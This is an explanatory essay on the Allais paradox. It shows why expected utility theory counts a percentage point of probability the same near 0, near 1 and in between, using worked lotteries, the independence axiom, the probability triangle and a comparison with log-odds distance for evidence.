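# Coherence arguments for expected utility and the Allais paradox: is a point of probability worth the same near 0, near 1 and in between?

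## What are the Allais choices, and why do they conflict with expected utility?

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953 as an objection to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Many people choose in a way that conflicts with the theory, however much or little they value the money. In the first choice, they give up a 10% chance of a much larger prize to raise their chance of winning something from 99% to 100%. In the second, they decline to give up the same chance of that prize to raise their chance of winning something from 10% to 11%. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since 1953 about whether these people or the theory is mistaken. Much of the argument is about whether a percentage point of probability must count the same wherever it falls between 0 and 1.

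### Lotteries and utility

A lottery (or gamble) is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. The lottery's expected value is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability, which here is $50 + $40 + $90, or $180. Seventeenth-century mathematicians such as Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat used expected value to measure how attractive a gamble is.

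*Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) introduces the subject with a game that poses a problem for the rule. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it comes up heads, and pays the player $1 if that takes one toss, $2 if it takes two, $4 if it takes three, and so on. Every possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than a moderate sum to play. In the eighteenth century, Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed a solution: a gain of $2,000 need not be worth twice as much to a person as a gain of $1,000.

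Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to a person, and it need not grow in proportion to money. To get the expected utility of a lottery, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

In Machina's example, a person with $50,000 whose utility grows with the logarithm of her wealth values the coin game at about $9.

Expected utility theory holds that a rational person ranks lotteries by this number, but it leaves the utilities up to her. Two people can rank the same gambles in opposite orders and both comply with the theory, because a second million means little to one and a great deal to the other. The scale is also arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the ranking of lotteries, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change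 which of two days is warmer. We can therefore give the worst outcome in a problem a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which keeps the algebra short.

Theorists disagree about what utilities represent. Allais thought they correspond to something real in a person, such as the strength of a desire, while many decision theorists of the mid-twentieth century treated them as a convenient way to write down preferences. The algebra of his problem is the same on either view.

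### The independence axiom

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason for ranking lotteries this way. They showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions ranks lotteries as if by expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four such conditions, or axioms. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity requires that if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y.

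The fourth is the independence axiom. If a person prefers X to Y, then she also prefers a chance p of X (otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (otherwise Z). For example, let p be 10% and Z be nothing. If she prefers $40 for sure to a coin toss for $100, then she must also prefer a 10% chance of $40 to a 10% chance of that coin toss, which is a 5% chance of $100.

Machina explains the reasoning behind the axiom with a biased coin. If the coin lands tails, the person gets Z whether she chose X or Y. If it lands heads, she is back to choosing between X and Y, which she has already ranked. On this reasoning, Z should never change her choice. Allais disagreed. He thought that what a person reasonably wants if the coin lands heads may depend on what she would have got if it had landed tails.

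Independence was a fairly new idea when Allais attacked it. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 axioms did not include it as a separate condition, and that others developed it gradually over the next few years. One of them, the economist Paul Samuelson, based his defence of expected utility on it.

### Allais's problem

Samuelson presented that defence at a conference in Paris in May 1952, where he and the statistician Leonard Savage led a mostly American group in favour of expected utility and Allais led the opposition. Allais's famous problem does not appear in the proceedings, but historians think he tried it on Savage in an informal conversation at the conference. It first appeared in print in 1953, most prominently in Allais's *Econometrica* article *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*.

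The original prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. At the exchange rate that Savage used, these came to roughly $285,000 and $1.4 million in 1952 dollars, according to Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*. The usual English version makes them $1 million and $5 million and keeps Allais's probabilities:

| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
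|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

The first choice is between A and B, the second between C and D. Many people choose A and then D. Each choice is easy to understand by itself. A makes a person a millionaire for certain, while B carries a 1% risk of winning nothing, which seems bad to accept when one doesn't have to. In the second choice, the person will probably win nothing either way, chances of 10% and 11% feel almost the same, and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million.

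Now set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $5 million at 1, and call the utility of $1 million u. The four expected utilities are:

- A: u
- B: 0.10 + 0.89u
- C: 0.11u
- D: 0.10

A person prefers A to B only if u > 0.10 + 0.89u. Subtracting 0.89u from both sides leaves 0.11u > 0.10. She prefers D to C only if 0.10 > 0.11u. These inequalities contradict each other, so no value of u allows both preferences.

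Taken separately, A and D are each consistent with expected utility theory. A person whose u is above 10/11 (about 0.909) prefers A and C, one whose u is below it prefers B and D, and one whose u is exactly 10/11 is indifferent in both choices. For example, someone for whom the first million is nearly everything might have u = 0.95. She takes A over B (0.95 against 0.9455) and C over D (0.1045 against 0.10). Someone with u = 0.5 takes B over A (0.545 against 0.5) and D over C (0.10 against 0.055). Both people comply with the theory. For any given person, the advantage of A over B equals the advantage of C over D, since both are 0.11u − 0.10. For the person with u = 0.95, this is 0.0045.

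Moving from B to A raises the chance of getting at least $1 million from 99% to 100%, but gives up a 10% chance of having $5 million instead of $1 million. Moving from D to C gives up the same 10% chance, but raises the chance of getting at least $1 million from 10% to 11%. So a person who chooses A and D thinks the increase from 99% to 100% justifies the loss and the increase from 10% to 11% does not. For an expected utility maximiser, the gain is 0.01u and the loss is 0.10(1 − u) in both cases.

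### Which axiom do the choices break?

The inequalities show a conflict with expected utility as a whole, and it takes a further step to trace the conflict to independence. Imagine that each lottery is a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
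| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

On the first 11 tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. The two choices differ only in what the other 89 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option the person picks. Economists call such a pair of choices a common-consequence problem. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* explains that independence requires her to disregard a payoff that does not depend on her choice.

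To apply the axiom, let X be $1 million for sure, and let Y be a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. A is an 11% chance of X and otherwise $1 million, while B is an 11% chance of Y and otherwise $1 million. C is an 11% chance of X and otherwise nothing, while D is an 11% chance of Y and otherwise nothing. The axiom therefore requires a person to choose A and C if she prefers X to Y, and B and D if she prefers Y to X. The 10/11 in the algebra is the expected utility of Y.

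This rewriting relies on one more assumption, which Mongin calls the principle of compound lotteries. It treats an 11% chance of a 10/11 chance of $5 million as equivalent to a 10% chance of $5 million. The probabilities are equal, but a person might still care whether she faces one draw or two. Mongin notes that anyone who chooses A and D could be rejecting this principle, independence, or both, and that experiments on the paradox alone cannot settle which. Most theorists have blamed independence. Mongin thinks perhaps the most influential reason is that alternatives to expected utility are mathematically easier to build if they keep the compound principle. The conflict with expected utility does not depend on this principle, because the four numbers computed above use only the final probabilities.

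### A second problem under the same name

A version that many readers meet first has a different structure. The rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, asks for a choice between these two:

- 1A: $24,000 for sure
- 1B: a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing

He then asks for a choice between these:

- 2A: a 34% chance of $24,000, and otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 33% chance of $27,000, and otherwise nothing

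The common answers are 1A and 2B. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning $27,000 a utility of 1, and winning $24,000 a utility of v. Preferring 1A to 1B requires v > 33/34, which is about 0.971. Preferring 2B to 2A requires 0.33 > 0.34v, or v < 33/34. Again, no value of v satisfies both inequalities.

Independence applies more directly to this case. 2A is a 34% chance of 1A, and 2B is a 34% chance of 1B, because 34% of 33/34 is 33%. (Yudkowsky loosely describes the second pair as a one-third chance of playing the first.) In the axiom, X is 1A, Y is 1B, p is 34% and Z is nothing. This is a common-ratio problem because the second choice reduces both options' chances of winning by the same factor. According to Machina, this type also goes back to an example in Allais's 1953 work.

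Popular accounts often call either problem "the Allais paradox". Yudkowsky says he changed Allais's numbers slightly to make the calculation easier and that the essential problem is the same. The University of British Columbia's teaching page *Allais paradox* uses a common-ratio problem with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 euros. Specialists sometimes use the name for both problems too, but they distinguish between them. In *Risk and Rationality*, for example, Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto (2021) write of "Common Consequence and Common Ratio Allais Paradoxes".

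Although the difference between the two problems hardly matters to an expected utility maximiser, since both test the same axiom, it is very important for finding out whether people value equal steps of probability equally. The next table shows how many percentage points of probability move when a person switches from the safer option to the riskier one in each choice.

| Switch | Points leaving the middle prize | Points going to the top prize | Points going to nothing |
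|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| C to D | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 1A to 1B | 100 | 97.1 | 2.9 |
| 2A to 2B | 34 | 33 | 1 |

In Allais's own problem, the two switches move the same number of points between the same outcomes and differ only in where they start. In Yudkowsky's problem, the first switch is almost three times the size of the second, but the ratio between the two chances of winning is 33 to 34 in both. Machina shows this geometrically by plotting each lottery's chance of the best outcome against its chance of the worst. Allais's four lotteries form a parallelogram, so the line from A to B has the same length and direction as the line from C to D. In a common-ratio problem such as Yudkowsky's, the two lines are parallel but differ in length.

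We can turn Yudkowsky's second pair into a common-consequence problem without changing 2A or 2B. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran an experiment, reproduced by Mongin, in which the second pair had the same chances of winning, 34% and 33%. They formed the first pair by adding a 66% chance of the middle prize to both options. With Yudkowsky's prizes, the first choice would be between $24,000 for sure and a lottery with a 33% chance of $27,000, a 66% chance of $24,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The condition for taking the sure money is still v > 33/34, so an expected utility maximiser answers this question exactly as she answers Yudkowsky's. But the risk of ending up with nothing is now 1%, compared with nearly 3% in 1B.

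Someone could defend choosing 1A and 2B in Yudkowsky's version by saying that 1B adds almost three percentage points of risk, while 2B adds only one. This is true, so a critic has to reply that the chance of the larger prize has shrunk in the same proportion as the risk. A person who chooses A and D in Allais's problem cannot use this defense, because B and D each add exactly one point. Comparing chances by their ratios does not help her either. In Yudkowsky's version, the ratio is 34 to 33 in both choices. In Allais's problem, the chance of winning something falls from 100 to 99 percent in the first choice and from 11 to 10 percent in the second, and she accepts the second loss even though it is proportionally larger.

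## Why does expected utility count a point of probability the same everywhere?

In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Zut Allais!* (2008), a follow-up to the post with the $24,000 and $27,000 gambles, a reader named Steve asked about an apparent contradiction. He remembered an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued that 0.99 is much further from 1 than 0.48 is from 0.49. If so, a person seems to have a good reason to pay extra for the last point of probability before certainty.

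Yudkowsky replied that the right measure of distance between two probabilities depends on what one wants to measure. Distances grow near 0 and 1, as the earlier essay said, when they measure how much evidence it takes to move a belief from one probability to the other. To measure what a change in probability is worth in a choice, he proposed asking how many units of probability would have to move from winning $24,000 to winning $27,000 to make up for one unit moving from winning $24,000 to winning nothing. By this measure, he wrote, the steps from about 0 to 0.01, from 0.33 to 0.34, and from 0.99 to about 1 are all the same length.

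In expected utility theory, shifting one percentage point of probability between two given outcomes changes a lottery's value by the same amount wherever the shift occurs between 0 and 1. We can call this the uniform measure. Yudkowsky credited it to the coherence proofs for expected utility, meaning theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A commenter replied about three years later that ratios of probability, or log odds, are what matter in this choice too. Yudkowsky did not derive the uniform measure in his comment, but the derivation is short.

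### The exchange rate between two shifts

Take any lottery over three outcomes with utilities 0, u and 1. Its expected utility is u times the chance of the middle outcome, plus the chance of the best one. Moving an amount d of probability from the middle outcome to the worst lowers this number by d × u. Moving an amount e from the middle outcome to the best raises it by e × (1 − u). The two shifts cancel out when

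e = d × u/(1 − u)

This formula does not depend on the starting lottery. A person with u = 0.5 needs one point moved to the best outcome for each point moved to the worst, and a person with u = 0.95 needs 19. These numbers are the same whether the chance of the worst outcome rises from 0% to 1%, from 33% to 34% or from 89% to 90%.

This exchange rate gives a simple way to restate the Allais paradox. In both of Allais's switches, from A to B and from C to D, ten points of probability move to $5 million and one moves to nothing. Someone who chooses A and D thinks the ten points are too few to make up for the one in the first switch but enough in the second, so their exchange rate is above 10 in the first and below 10 in the second. In Yudkowsky's version of the problem, both riskier options offer 33 points for every point lost, and people who give the common answers have a rate above 33 in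 the first choice and below 33 in the second.

The uniform measure gives a shift of probability between the same two outcomes the same value anywhere on the scale, but shifts between different outcomes can differ in value. For a person with u = 0.95, moving a point of probability from nothing to $1 million adds 0.0095 to a lottery's value, while moving a point from $1 million to $5 million adds only 0.0005. The measure also doesn't restrict how much she dislikes risk, which depends on u.

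Testing whether a point of probability counts the same everywhere takes at least three outcomes. For a ticket that pays either $100 or nothing, someone might offer $25 if the chance of winning is 50%, $81 if it is 90% and, in general, $100 × p² if it is p. She may be giving extra weight to points of probability near certainty. But she may also be an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of the amount she wins, because such a person would offer the same prices. Allais needed a middle prize so that he could offer a person the same exchange twice, with the same three sums of money, at different places on the probability scale.

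Machina also applies the rule to a disaster that has a probability p and causes a loss L. Replacing one large nuclear plant with two smaller ones, for example, roughly doubles the chance of an accident but makes each accident less severe. Under expected utility, cutting the chance of a given loss by one percentage point is worth the same whether the chance starts at 10% or at 2%. The harm from a small increase in L, however, is proportional to p, so if p doubles, the cut in p needed to offset that increase doubles as well. This holds for every utility function, which makes it a fairly strong prediction about which trade-offs people would accept.

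### The probability triangle

Economists often show the exchange rate on a diagram that HET Website's *The Early Debates* traces to the economist Jacob Marschak's work of 1950. Machina used it widely, and it often carries both their names. The horizontal axis gives a lottery's chance of the worst outcome and the vertical axis its chance of the best. The middle outcome gets whatever probability is left. Since the two chances cannot add up to more than 1, all possible lotteries over the three outcomes fit inside a triangle. Allais's four lotteries have these positions:

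| Lottery | Across: chance of nothing | Up: chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.89 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A is in the bottom left corner, where the middle prize is certain. C is far to the right along the bottom edge. The lines from A to B and from C to D are parallel. Each rises by 0.10 as it goes 0.01 to the right, so both have a slope of 10.

Moving up or to the left improves a lottery for anyone who prefers more money to less. Moving up and to the right has a benefit and a cost, so somewhere in that direction there are lotteries exactly as good as the one we started from. A line through all the lotteries that a person finds equally good is an indifference curve. For an expected utility maximiser, its slope is the rate at which she must gain chances of the best outcome to make up for chances of the worst, which is u/(1 − u). HET Website derives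 the general version for outcomes x₁, x₂ and x₃, from worst to best:

slope = [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] / [u(x₃) − u(x₂)]

No probabilities appear on the right-hand side, so the slope is the same everywhere in the triangle. The curves are therefore parallel straight lines. Machina points out that the slope of a single line is then enough to work out a person's preferences over the whole triangle.

The more cautious a person is, the steeper her lines. If she cared only about expected value, their slope would be 1/4 with Allais's prizes, because losing $1 million is a quarter as bad as gaining $4 million is good. If she is indifferent between A and B, their slope is 10, so she demands 40 times as much compensation. Under expected utility, all her lines have the same slope, however cautious she is. But to choose both A over B and D over C, she needs curves with a slope above 10 on the left side of the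 triangle and below 10 on the right. Machina describes such curves as fanning out.

We can derive the straight and parallel lines from the independence axiom without mentioning utilities. If a person finds lotteries X and Y equally good, we can offer her a coin toss that gives her X on heads and Y on tails. Independence, which Machina states for indifference as well as for preference, lets us replace X with Y on heads without making the toss better or worse. She then gets Y either way, so the original toss is as good as Y. The same reasoning works for a biased coin. In the triangle, a mixture of two lotteries lies on the straight line between them, so every point on the line from X to Y is equally good.

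The lines are parallel because of independence. If X and Y are equally good, then a coin toss between X and any third lottery, R, is as good as a coin toss between Y and R. Each of these mixtures lies halfway to R, so the line joining them is parallel to the line from X to Y and half as long. Choosing a different R moves this shorter line to a different part of the triangle but doesn't change its direction. In Allais's problem, R is $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second.

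Some economists worried that independence ignores the way goods can complement each other. HET Website answers with an example about two travel agencies. One gives its customers a free ticket to Paris, the other a free ticket to London, and a certain customer prefers Paris. Then both agencies introduce a 20% chance that a customer will get vouchers for London theatres instead of the plane ticket. The vouchers would go well with a trip to London, but no customer gets both, so they give this customer no reason to switch to the London agency. Only one outcome of a lottery ever happens, so its outcomes can't complement each other the way goods consumed together can.

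### How the von Neumann–Morgenstern proof works

So far, we have mostly taken the expected utility formula for granted. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives it. Although they did not list independence separately, the economist Edmond Malinvaud showed in 1952 that their axioms imply it. By then, Marschak and Samuelson had each proposed the axiom independently. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, argued that adding a fourth postulate to three others lets us define utility as the quantity whose expectation a rational person maximises. The modern version of the proof has four steps, which we can follow with Allais's prizes:

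1. Consider gambles that pay only the best outcome ($5 million) or the worst (nothing). By independence, a person who prefers $5 million to nothing prefers whichever of these gambles has the higher chance of $5 million.
2. By continuity, there is some chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing, that is exactly as good to her as $1 million for sure. Call this chance u. It is the utility of $1 million.
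3. Wherever a lottery contains $1 million, replace it with the gamble from step 2. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one.
4. Multiply out the probabilities. The lottery now pays only $5 million or nothing, and its overall chance of $5 million is the sum of each original outcome's probability times its utility. By step 1, she prefers the lottery for which this number is higher.

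Suppose a sure $1 million is exactly as good to a person as a 95% chance of $5 million. Lottery B has a 10% chance of $5 million, and its 89% chance of $1 million is as good to her as another 84.55% chance of $5 million (89% × 0.95), so B is as good as a 94.55% chance in total. A is as good as a 95% chance, C as a 10.45% chance and D as a 10% chance. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the equivalent chance of winning the best prize, $5 million.

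The uniform measure enters in step 3. In step 2, the person judged $1 million when it was certain. Step 3 applies the number from that judgement to lotteries where $1 million has a chance of 89% or 11%. In each lottery, every point of probability on $1 million becomes 0.95 points on $5 million and 0.05 points on nothing. Step 4 is then only multiplication, provided the person treats a two-stage draw like a single draw with the same final chances.

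Someone who wants to give certainty extra weight therefore has to object at step 3. Suppose our person, with her 95%, prefers D to C, so that an 11% chance of $1 million is worse to her than a 10% chance of $5 million. According to step 3, an 11% chance of $1 million is worth as much to her as a 10.45% chance of $5 million. She must therefore think that the gamble from step 2 is a fair replacement for a sure $1 million but not for an 11% chance of $1 million. Her view is coherent in the sense that it involves no arithmetical mistake. Whether it is reasonable depends on whether the other 89% should matter to the exchange.

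*How a Certain Internal Consistency Entails the Expected Utility Dogma* (1988) derives expected utility from a substitution rule. A person can always replace some of a lottery's outcomes with their certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that she finds equally good. The certainty equivalent gets the combined probability of the outcomes it replaces. Anyone who accepts all such replacements has to maximise expected utility, and the paper concludes that this rules out the alternative theories of Allais and Machina.

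The proof defines utility by means of a gamble and then values gambles by utility, but this isn't circular, because the definition uses only one comparison for each outcome. That the same number works in every other lottery is a further claim, which researchers can check. Machina describes a common way of measuring utility that allows such a check. An experimenter asks for the sure sum that a subject finds as good as a 50% chance of some large prize, and gives that sum a utility of 0.5. The sum that is as good as a 50% chance of the first sum gets 0.25, and so on until there are enough points to draw a curve. If the experimenter uses 25% chances instead, with the utilities adjusted to match, the answers should trace the same curve. In several studies from the 1970s and 1980s, higher probabilities tended to produce higher curves, so the subjects were not counting a point of probability the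 same everywhere.

### Why no other distance works

Two conditions rule out every alternative formula for the distance between probabilities. Let D(q, p) be the distance from a chance q to a higher chance p of winning $1 million rather than nothing.

Distances along the probability scale should add up. If a person's chance rises from 10% to 12%, the improvement should be the same size whether the chance rises all at once or goes to 11% first. So for any r between q and p, D(q, p) = D(q, r) + D(r, p).

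They should also stay the same when the common outcome changes. Suppose ten of 100 tickets win, and one losing ticket becomes a winner. The person's chance rises from 10% to 11%. If the other 89 losing tickets had been winners too, the same change would have raised her chance from 99% to 100%. If the outcome on those 89 tickets doesn't affect the value of changing this one, then D(q + c, p + c) = D(q, p) for every c that keeps the chances between 0 and 1.

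Divide the scale into 100 steps of one point each. By the condition about the common outcome, all the steps have the same length. Because lengths add up, each is a hundredth of the distance from 0 to 1. The argument works just as well for a thousand steps or a million, so it covers every distance that we can write as a fraction. Any remaining distance lies between two fractions as close together as we like, and since a higher chance is always better, it cannot jump out of line. This leaves only

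D(q, p) = K × (p − q)

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit, like the choice between inches and centimetres.

Neither condition is enough on its own. The squared difference, (p − q)², is unaffected by the common outcome, but it is not additive, because a step of two points counts four times as much as a step of one. Distances in log odds are additive, but the same step counts for more near 0 and 1. The same is true of many weighting functions. A weighting function w(p) replaces the probability p when a person values a lottery, so the distance is w(p) − w(q). These distances are additive whatever the shape of w. If w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, they stay the same under a change in the common outcome only when w(p) = p, which is expected utility. So people who defend uneven weights can keep additivity, but they have to explain why 89 tickets that a choice does not affect should change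 what the choice is worth.

When Yudkowsky told Steve that one must "preserve the right invariance relative to the right transformation", he was thinking of another kind of change, which happens when a person learns something. His second pair of gambles is a 34% chance of playing the first pair. If a die roll reveals that this chance has come up, all the distances between the two options grow by the same factor. The exchange is still 33 to 1, so an expected utility maximiser has no reason to change her mind. If a person's distances did not all grow by the same factor, the die roll could reverse her preference. This is why Yudkowsky warns that she will become a money pump, paying for trades that leave her worse off.

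### The distance for evidence

The essay Steve remembered is *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences. It starts from odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Odds are convenient because evidence multiplies them. If an observation is twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, seeing it doubles the claim's odds.

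The essay illustrates this with a six-sided die. A bell has a 20% chance of ringing if the die shows 1 and a 10% chance otherwise. Before the bell rings, the odds of a 1 are 1 to 5. The bell is twice as likely to ring on a 1, so hearing it doubles the odds to 2 to 5, a probability of about 29%.

The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so equally strong evidence always moves the log odds by the same amount. According to the essay, the physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended this scale. The essay uses decibels, where adding 10 multiplies the odds by ten. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 is at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false adds 20 decibels, raising the claim to about −20 decibels, or a probability of about 0.01.

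On this scale, steps of one percentage point have very different lengths:

| Step in probability | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true | Distance in decibels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
| 0.48 to 0.49 | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| 0.99 to 1 | no finite number is enough | infinite |

The step from 0.98 to 0.99 is more than 17 times as long as the step from 0.48 to 0.49. The last step to 1 is infinitely long, which is why the essay proposes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities. That is probably also why Yudkowsky wrote "~0" and "~1" in his reply to Steve.

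We can justify log odds by nearly the same argument as the uniform measure. Distances should again add up, but now they should stay the same when a single piece of evidence updates both of the beliefs we are comparing. Such evidence multiplies both odds by the same number, so it moves both log odds by the same amount. By the same reasoning about equal steps, the distance must then be proportional to the difference in log odds. The uniform measure differs because people use it to track another kind of change, such as a change to the common outcome of a lottery, which adds the same amount to both probabilities.

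The two distances can apply to the same event without conflict. Suppose a person holds a ticket that pays $1 million if a certain claim is true, and then learns something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If she gave the claim a 50% chance beforehand, her chance of winning rises to about 67%, a gain of nearly 17 points. If she gave it 98%, her chance rises to just under 99%, a gain of about one point. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but for an expected utility maximiser the first gain is worth about 17 times as much.

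So Steve was right about the essay, but it does not help a person who chooses A and D. It is hard to become 99% sure of something and much harder to become 99.9% sure, but the effort needed to reach a probability doesn't measure what it is worth to somebody who has it. In Allais's problem, nobody has to gather evidence, because the problem states the chances. Making the hundredth ticket a winner takes as much work as making the eleventh one.

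Hobson summarizes the distinction in a later post, *Probability space has 2 metrics* (a metric is a measure of distance). The difference in log odds is the right measure for updating on evidence. If an action changes the chance of an event from p to q, the change matters in proportion to the plain difference between p and q, multiplied by the event's utility. Hobson then speculates that people may use a single sense of distance, somewhere between the two, for both purposes. Such people would care too much about small changes in probability near 0 and 1 when making choices. They would also change their minds too easily about very likely or very unlikely claims, because moving from odds of 10,000 to 1 down to 1,000 to 1 would seem to take less evidence than moving from 10 to 1 down to even odds, although both take equally strong evidence.

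The post does not test this appealing explanation for the Allais choices. One commenter pointed out that people may make the opposite mistake and treat one in a million and one in a trillion as much the same. In another comment, someone suggested an experiment with a pack of cards, some blue on both sides and some blue on one side and red on the other. People would bet on the colour of a card's hidden side before and after seeing a blue face. If Hobson is right, they should change their log odds more when nearly all the cards are of one type than when the types are evenly mixed.

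Log odds measure evidence for or against a single claim, but philosophers disagree about how to measure closeness between beliefs for other purposes. Lukits (2021), in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*, gives an example in which two popular measures give different answers. Sherlock Holmes thinks there is a 1/3 chance that Mr. R. committed a crime, a 1/2 chance that Ms. S. did and a 1/6 chance that Ms. T. did. He then finds evidence that raises the chance of a male culprit to 1/2, and wants to stay as close as possible to his old beliefs. If he measures closeness by ordinary geometric distance, he should give Ms. S. 5/12 and Ms. T. 1/12. If he uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, he should give them 3/8 and 1/8, which keeps their chances in the original ratio of 3 to 1. Lukits finds faults in both approaches. This disagreement doesn't affect the arithmetic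 of odds, but it is a reason to specify the purpose when speaking of the distance between two beliefs.

### Having probabilities is not enough

The uniform measure does not follow from the rules of probability. Under those rules, probabilities add up: if each of 100 tickets has a 1% chance, any 11 of them have an 11% chance between them. But a person can accept this without counting each ticket equally when she chooses.

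The history of the subject encouraged this thought. Economists and statisticians wanted to work out a person's probabilities from her choices, such as which events she would rather bet on. The classical methods all assumed the independence axiom or Savage's sure-thing principle, a similar rule for bets on events. According to the principle, if two options have the same outcome whenever some event happens, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Anyone who satisfied a method's assumptions could be shown both to have probabilities and to maximise expected utility.

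In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) derived a person's probabilities from her choices in a setting like Savage's, without assuming or implying that she maximises expected utility. These are ordinary probabilities. According to the abstract of their 1990 working paper, the derivation "satisfies the axioms of classical probability theory".

Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, describe such a person as choosing in two stages. She first uses her probabilities to turn each option into a lottery, then ranks the lotteries by expected utility or some other rule. In their view, Savage's axioms deliver "too much" for a theory of probability, because using probabilities is more basic than any particular formula for valuing lotteries.

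A person who chooses A and D can meet every requirement of the first stage. She can believe that all 100 tickets are equally likely, prefer a bet on any 11 tickets to a bet on any 10, and correctly calculate that B has a 1% chance of paying nothing. She departs from expected utility only at the second stage, when she ranks the four lotteries. If we describe her as giving extra weight to the last point of probability before certainty, that weight is part of how she values lotteries, not a belief about how often she will win.

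An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which Epstein and Zhang discuss, illustrates a problem at the first stage. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". No set of probabilities fits both preferences. The first implies that red is likelier than blue, so "red or green" must be likelier than "blue or green", but the second implies the reverse. People who make these choices do not seem to be using probabilities for the colours. People who make Allais's choices, by contrast, can agree with an expected utility maximiser about every probability in the problem.

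Machina thinks that an adviser should treat the two stages differently. If a client gives two mutually exclusive events chances of 30% and 20%, and gives a 60% chance to neither happening, the figures add up to 110% and at least one has to change. Machina compares this to a client who reports an inconsistent length, width and area for a living room. He compares systematic departures from expected utility to wanting purple polka-dot carpet, which is up to the person whose room it is. Savage would have disagreed, since he regarded the sure-thing principle as a requirement of rational choice. But his case depends on that principle or something like it, because someone who gets all the chances right breaks no rule of probability by paying more for the hundredth ticket than for the eleventh.

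## Can the utility of money justify different choices at high and low probabilities?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers defended the common choices by pointing to what people need money for. One described needing a $20,000 operation within three hours, with no other way to pay for it. For that patient, a sure $24,000 means survival, while a 33/34 chance of $27,000 leaves almost a 3% chance of death, so 1A is the better choice. But as others replied in the comments on *The Allais Paradox*, the same patient should also choose 2A, because a 34% chance of living is better than 33%.

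Let u be the utility of winning $24,000, on a scale where winning nothing is 0 and winning $27,000 is 1. In both of Yudkowsky's choices, A is better if u is above 33/34 (about 0.971), and B is better if u is below it. The patient's u is close to 1, since the last $3,000 hardly matters to her. A billionaire's u is about 24/27, or 0.889, so he should choose B both times. A need for money can therefore justify choosing A both times or B both times, but not switching between them.

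The commenter michaelsullivan made a more careful, and partly correct, objection in reply to Yudkowsky's comment on distances between probabilities. He accepted Yudkowsky's point for these particular gambles. But if the first choice had been between chances of 1 and 0.99, instead of 1 and 33/34, he thought that "normal utility of money functions" could make it reasonable to choose A in one case and B in the other. He concluded that ratios of probability are what matter, and therefore that log odds are the right measure of distance for choices as well as for evidence.

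### Changing 33/34 to 0.99

The changed first choice is between $24,000 for sure and a 99% chance of $27,000. The second choice stays as it was, with a 34% chance of $24,000 against a 33% chance of $27,000. In each, we can work out what a person gains and loses by switching from A to B:

| Choice | Gain from switching to B | Loss from switching to B | B is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% or 99% | 0.99(1 − u) | 0.01u | u < 0.99 |
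| 34% or 33% | 0.33(1 − u) | 0.01u | u < 0.971 |

The two conditions now differ, so anyone whose u lies between 0.971 and 0.99 should choose differently in the two cases. For example, someone with u = 0.98 loses 0.0098 by switching to B in either case. Near certainty she also gains 0.0198, so she should take B, but at low odds she gains only 0.0066, so she should keep A.

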